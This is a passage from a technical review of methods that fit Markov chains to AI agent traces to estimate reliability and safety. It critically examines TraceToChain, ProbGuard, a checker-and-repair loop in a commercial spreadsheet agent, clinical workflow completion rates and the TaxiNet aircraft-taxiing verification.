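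On the seven example chains, the median width was about 0.11 for the credible intervals and between 0.08 and 0.10 for the bootstrap. The widest interval had a width of 0.34. The 95% level applies to each interval separately, and a chain with five clusters and two endings has 35 transition probabilities. By the union bound, a level of about 99.86% for each interval would give a joint 95% guarantee. The paper argues that the uncertainty carries over to the success probability but does not report an interval for it, though that is the interval most users would want.

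### Two tests of fit

TraceToChain accepts a fitted chain only if it passes two tests.

The success-time test compares the observed distribution of the number of steps in successful runs with the distribution the chain predicts. It uses the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which is based on the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. The chain passes if the p-value is above 0.05.

The order test checks whether the previous state still helps predict the next one once the current state is known. It fits a second-order model, with separate probabilities for every pair of successive states, and compares it with the first-order model using the Akaike information criterion, which favours a better fit but penalises each extra parameter. With five states and two endings, the second-order model has about 150 free probabilities instead of 30, so it is preferred only if it raises the log-likelihood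 by more than about 120. A small set of traces may not contain that much evidence, even if the agent's behaviour depends on earlier steps.

The developers tried both tests on simulated data. Neither test rejected any of 30 corpora of 300 traces each, all generated from a true first-order chain. On 15 corpora generated from a process with second-order memory, the success-time test rejected none and the order test rejected all 15. A first-order chain can evidently match the number of steps that runs take even when it misdescribes how they move between states, so checking only the timing is not enough.

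The success-time test is more useful for detecting a mix of tasks. In the earlier mix of easy and hard tasks, with a perfect checker and no cap, hard tasks account for most of the attempts, so pooling all attempts gives a success rate of 0.18. The fitted chain then predicts that 18% of runs succeed on the first attempt, but the true figure is 50%. With 200 successful runs, a gap above about 0.10 is enough to reject the chain.

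Both tests miss some differences between tasks. If the agent always succeeds on half the tasks and always fails on the rest, at the same speed, the results from one run per task look exactly like those from a chain with a success probability of 0.5. Only repeated runs of the same task can reveal the difference. The paper suggests comparing *R*ᵏ, where *R* is the chain's success probability, with the share of tasks on which all *k* runs succeed. If that share is much larger than *R*ᵏ, the runs are not independent draws from one chain.

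### Recovering a known chain

For the main experiment, the developers built seven artificial chains whose states imitate MAST, a published classification of failures in multi-agent systems. They generated 400 traces from each, added noise to the step features and cut about 5% of the runs short. For each artificial chain, TraceToChain fitted a chain to 200 of the traces, and the developers compared the fitted chain with the other 200.

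All seven chains passed the success-time test on the held-out traces, and the lowest p-value was 0.78. The developers then compared the predicted and observed probabilities of success within a given number of steps, up to 50. The largest error for each corpus was at most 0.053, with a median of 0.048 across the seven corpora. Sampling error in 200 test runs can produce gaps of this size even when the chain is exactly right, so the program's results were about as good as this test could measure.

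But every trace came from a true Markov chain, so the experiment tests only whether the program can recover such a chain from noisy logs. The paper acknowledges that this does not show whether real agents behave like one. It defers recorded runs from SWE-bench (software repairs) and τ-bench (customer service) to future work, because using them first requires a stable way of describing each step.

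The seven chains are named after real agent designs, such as ReAct, which alternates reasoning with actions. One table ranks chains with these names by their probability of eventual success, from 0.450 for Toolformer down to 0.058 for ReAct. These figures are illustrations derived from public summaries and are weak evidence about the designs themselves. Elsewhere, the paper lists the probabilities of success and failure from each of ReAct's states. The probability of eventual success is a weighted average, over the states, of success's share of the total exit probability, so it must lie between 0.29 and 0.51. The table's 0.058 is outside this range, so the two ReAct chains are evidently different models with the same name.

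If a chain fits, a team can use it to screen changes to the scaffold before paying for new runs. A small change at one state changes the run's success probability by roughly the expected number of visits to that state times the change in the average success probability of its successors. In the retry loop with *p* = 0.6, *a* = 0.9 and *b* = 0.1, a run visits *drafting* 1.72 times on average, and success has probability 0.993 from *correct draft* and 0.838 from *wrong draft*. The product 1.72 × (0.993 − 0.838) is 0.27, which equals the derivative of the success probability with respect to *p*.

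### States made from safety conditions

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) also learns a Markov chain from traces, but an expert defines its states. The expert writes yes/no conditions that matter for safety, and each combination of answers is a state. For a household robot, the conditions might be whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen and whether it has been away longer than allowed. The chain gives the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state.

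The transition probabilities again come from counts. In the stove example, the agent moved from "stove off, in the kitchen" to "stove on" in 31 of 184 observations, or 16.8%. ProbGuard also adds 1 to the counts, but only for transitions that the expert's rules allow. For instance, a car that has crashed cannot reach its destination. Scaffolds would benefit from the same restriction, because their code rules out many transitions to which plain Laplace smoothing would give a nonzero probability.

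The stove conditions also show how easily a choice of states can break the Markov assumption. The state records only whether the time limit has passed, so the chain predicts the same risk after one minute away from the stove as after nine. For traffic rules with deadlines, Wang and colleagues avoid this problem by adding a countdown to the state. They name the Markov assumption as a threat to their results but do not test it.

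Each chain was learned from 30 traces. The household agent was a ReAct agent running on GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, while the driving system did not use a language model. Estimating a single reachability probability from raw frequencies to within 0.1 with 95% confidence takes between 185 and 1,016 traces, according to the paper's own analysis. The lower figure comes from Hoeffding's inequality for one unknown probability. With 30 traces, the Hoeffding margin is 0.25, so a true risk of 10% could be estimated as a third.

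A stronger guarantee, which covers many properties of the chain at once, would need between 530 and about 100,000 traces for the household tasks. It was infeasible for the driving task, where the car stays in the same state more than 99.9% of the time and moves between some states with a probability below 0.00001. Tiny errors in such rates can completely change the long-run result, and Wang and colleagues went back to raw frequencies for the driving task. Even with enough traces, the guarantee covers only sampling error, not errors from badly chosen states.

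| | TraceToChain | ProbGuard |
|---|---|---|
| States | Clusters of similar steps | Combinations of an expert's yes/no conditions |
| Data per chain | 200 artificial traces in the held-out test | 30 recorded traces |
| Smoothing | Adds 1 to every transition | Adds 1 to allowed transitions; none for driving |
| Sampling error | Credible and bootstrap intervals | Required sample sizes, which the experiments did not meet |
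| Markov assumption | Two tests of fit | Named as a threat |

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* also mentions TriCEGAR, a 2026 system that learns its abstraction from agents' traces. The paper presents the tests and intervals as its contribution and does not claim that fitting chains to traces is new.

### A checking loop in a commercial agent

In *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?*, Dastidar (2026) measured the error rates of a single checker rather than fitting a whole chain. The agent is Leni, a commercial AI business analyst made by the company that Dastidar founded and runs as chief executive. After each action, the checker compares the result with the instruction, and the agent tries to correct whatever the checker flags.

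Suppose a step is correct with probability *p* before the check. Four more rates determine its reliability afterwards:

- *c*, the catch rate, is the probability that the checker flags a wrong step. It equals 1 − *b* in the running example (and has nothing to do with the cost of a check, for which *c* stood earlier).
- *r*, the fix rate, is the probability that the agent repairs a flagged error.
- *f*, the false-alarm rate, is the probability that the checker flags a correct step, or 1 − *a* in the running example.
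- *d*, the breakage rate, is the probability that a needless correction damages a correct step. Dastidar calls it *b*, which already has another meaning here.

The step is then correct with probability

*p*′ = *p*(1 − *fd*) + (1 − *p*)*cr*.

The first term covers correct steps that survive the check, and the second covers wrong steps that the agent catches and fixes. The loop helps only if (1 − *p*)*cr* is greater than *pfd*. This can be hard to achieve with a good model, because there are few errors to fix and many correct steps to damage. At *p* = 0.95, a loop that catches half the errors and fixes half of those does more harm than good if it damages more than 1.3% of correct steps.

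The formula also covers a scaffold that replaces a rejected draft with one new draft and accepts it unchecked. Here *r* = *p* and *d* = 1 − *p*, so *p*′ = *p* + *p*(1 − *p*)(*c* − *f*). The retry helps exactly when the catch rate is higher than the false-alarm rate, or equivalently when *a* > *b*.

Dastidar measured the rates on 400 spreadsheet tasks from the benchmark SpreadsheetBench Verified. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, edited each workbook, and the free office program LibreOffice recalculated it. A small model trained for the purpose then compared the new values with the instruction. The loop ran on 397 tasks, and the benchmark's reference files determined which workbooks were really correct:

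| Rate | Data | Estimate | 95% Clopper-Pearson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catch, *c* | 8 of 40 wrong workbooks flagged | 0.20 | 0.091 to 0.356 |
| Fix, *r* | 6 of 8 flagged errors repaired | 0.75 | 0.349 to 0.968 |
| False alarm, *f* | 0 of 357 correct workbooks flagged | 0 | 0 to 0.010 |
| Breakage, *d* | no false alarms to observe | none | 0 to 1 |

The checker missed four out of five errors but raised no false alarms. Dastidar reports that the loop's measured gain of 1.5 percentage points matches (1 − *p*)*cr*. The two figures must match because both come from the same six repaired workbooks: (40/397) × (8/40) × (6/8) = 6/397. A test of the formula would estimate the rates on one set of tasks and use them to predict the gain on another.

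Dastidar also concludes that a loop with a false-alarm rate near zero cannot hurt, but the intervals do not quite support this. If *c* and *r* are at their lower ends, *f* is at its upper end and every false alarm does damage, the loop gains 0.3 percentage points and loses 0.9. The outcomes give a clearer answer, since the loop reportedly changed the results of six tasks, all for the better. If it were as likely to hurt as to help, the probability that all six changes would be improvements is 1 in 64.

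The agent modified its output after the first check on 26 tasks, although the checker flagged only eight. If the agent also changes workbooks that the checker did not flag, the formula does not account for any repairs or damage from those changes.

The counts show that repairing the two flagged errors that the agent failed to fix would have added 0.5 points. Dastidar estimates that a better catch rate could add up to 8 points, assuming the agent repairs every newly caught error. At the measured fix rate, catching all 32 missed errors would add 6 points.

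Most of Leni's advantage came from its prompts and scaffold. The bare model scored 80.25% on the benchmark's leaderboard. The score rose to 89.75% with Leni's prompts and scaffold, and to 91.25% when the loop was added. In a single further run, the model that had written the workbooks also checked them, and the number of repaired workbooks fell from six to two. That fits the concern about checkers that share the model's mistakes, though the numbers are tiny.

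For a task of *n* dependent steps, Dastidar raises *p*′ to the power *n*. With *p* = 0.95 and the measured *c* and *r*, ten steps would succeed 65% of the time instead of 60%. This calculation applies rates measured on whole spreadsheet tasks to single steps and assumes that the steps succeed or fail independently. The model implies that checking matters more in longer tasks, but Dastidar could not confirm this with his results on GAIA, a benchmark of long tool-using tasks, and he calls the prediction untested.

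### One call in a clinical workflow

The largest sample comes from a pilot of GraphFlow, a system that runs workflows drawn as diagrams. Morris, Valles and Hosseini Ghomi (2026) report in *GraphFlow* that 8,473 of 8,728 runs (97.08%) at three clinics during 2025 completed. A run counted as complete once it had created an order in the clinic's health-record system, so the figure is the success rate of one call to outside software rather than of a language model. It does not measure whether the order was correct.

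Morris and colleagues use this rate to illustrate how errors build up. Five such calls would all succeed 86% of the time and ten would succeed 74% of the time, if every call has the same rate and failures are independent. They warn that neither condition usually holds. Their own figures show how far apart the clinics were:

| Clinic | Runs | Completed | Ten independent calls at this rate |
|---|---|---|---|
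| Telemedicine practice | 6,987 | 98.96% | 90% |
| Family practice | 102 | 100% | 100% |
| Clinic in a large organisation | 1,639 | 88.90% | 31% |
| All runs pooled | 8,728 | 97.08% | 74% |

Averaging the last column over the runs at each clinic gives 79%, more than the pooled 74%, as the inequality for repeated successes implies. Neither number would be useful to the clinic in the large organisation, whose rate would be 31%.

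Failures within a clinic are probably not independent either. Many occurred because a provider lacked permission to place orders in a department, and the next call by the same provider would presumably fail too. If the ten calls always succeeded or failed together, all ten would succeed 97% of the time. Without any assumption about how the failures are related, the pooled rate implies only that all ten would succeed at least 71% of the time. Retrying would not fix a missing permission, so a model of this step needs a separate state for that kind of failure.

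### Confidence intervals around a neural network

The closest precedent for combining these measurements with formal verification comes from aviation. In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) studied an experimental Boeing system that steers aircraft along taxiways. A neural network called TaxiNet estimates the aircraft's heading and its distance from the centre line from a camera image. A conventional controller then determines whether to turn.

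A confusion matrix replaced the network and the camera, because the network was too complex to analyse directly. The matrix is a table that counts how often each true position leads to each estimate. It was built from 11,108 labelled images, with distance divided into five classes and heading into three. Of 7,035 images taken while the aircraft pointed straight ahead, the network classified 4,748 correctly, which gives a transition probability of 0.675. The controller and the aircraft's movements follow fixed rules, so the whole system becomes a Markov chain. The retry loop's rates *a* and *b* also form a confusion matrix, with two rows.

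The system can also include a retry loop, which takes another picture, up to a limit, when an image fails a check on the network's internal activity. The check passes 82.1% of images, and heading accuracy was 76% on those, compared with 70% on all images. The chain treats repeated failures as independent, so the probability of three in a row is 0.179³, or 0.6%. But if low sun causes the failure, the next picture will probably fail as well.

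With point estimates, PRISM computed the probability of leaving the taxiway over a 30-step horizon in less than 0.1 seconds. Păsăreanu and colleagues then used FACT to compute confidence intervals. FACT produced them for a four-step horizon, but not for any longer horizon within a two-hour limit. The two confusion matrices contain 17 free probabilities once unobserved transitions are removed. These recur at every step, so the solution function probably grows very quickly with the horizon. Păsăreanu and colleagues also considered the fragment method, but found its tool not yet mature enough for their models.

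An interval Markov chain might have avoided this obstacle, because its bounds can be computed without a solution function. A horizon of 30 would then be easy to handle, though the bounds could be looser.

FACT's analysis also made a risky simplification by leaving out every transition that never occurred in the data. The network never placed the aircraft on the right in the 398 images taken from far left of the centre line, but the 95% Clopper-Pearson interval for that error still reaches 0.9%. Such an error would turn the aircraft the wrong way near the edge of the taxiway, so FACT's intervals may understate the risk. The same problem arises for a scaffold whose checker has accepted no wrong answers so far.

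### Guarantees over ranges of rates

TraceToChain and ProbGuard each evaluate a single fitted chain. Neither checks a requirement over a region of rates or solves an interval MDP, although the counts they collect would be enough to build the intervals. TraceToChain lists a connection to PRISM and Storm as future work.

Dantas and colleagues surveyed research on agent safety, searching six databases between 20 and 29 May 2026. From the 38 studies included, they concluded that no system gives formally grounded safety guarantees for an agent's whole task. Their main search terms covered model checking and runtime verification but not parametric or interval models, so the survey cannot show whether anyone has applied such models to a real scaffold.
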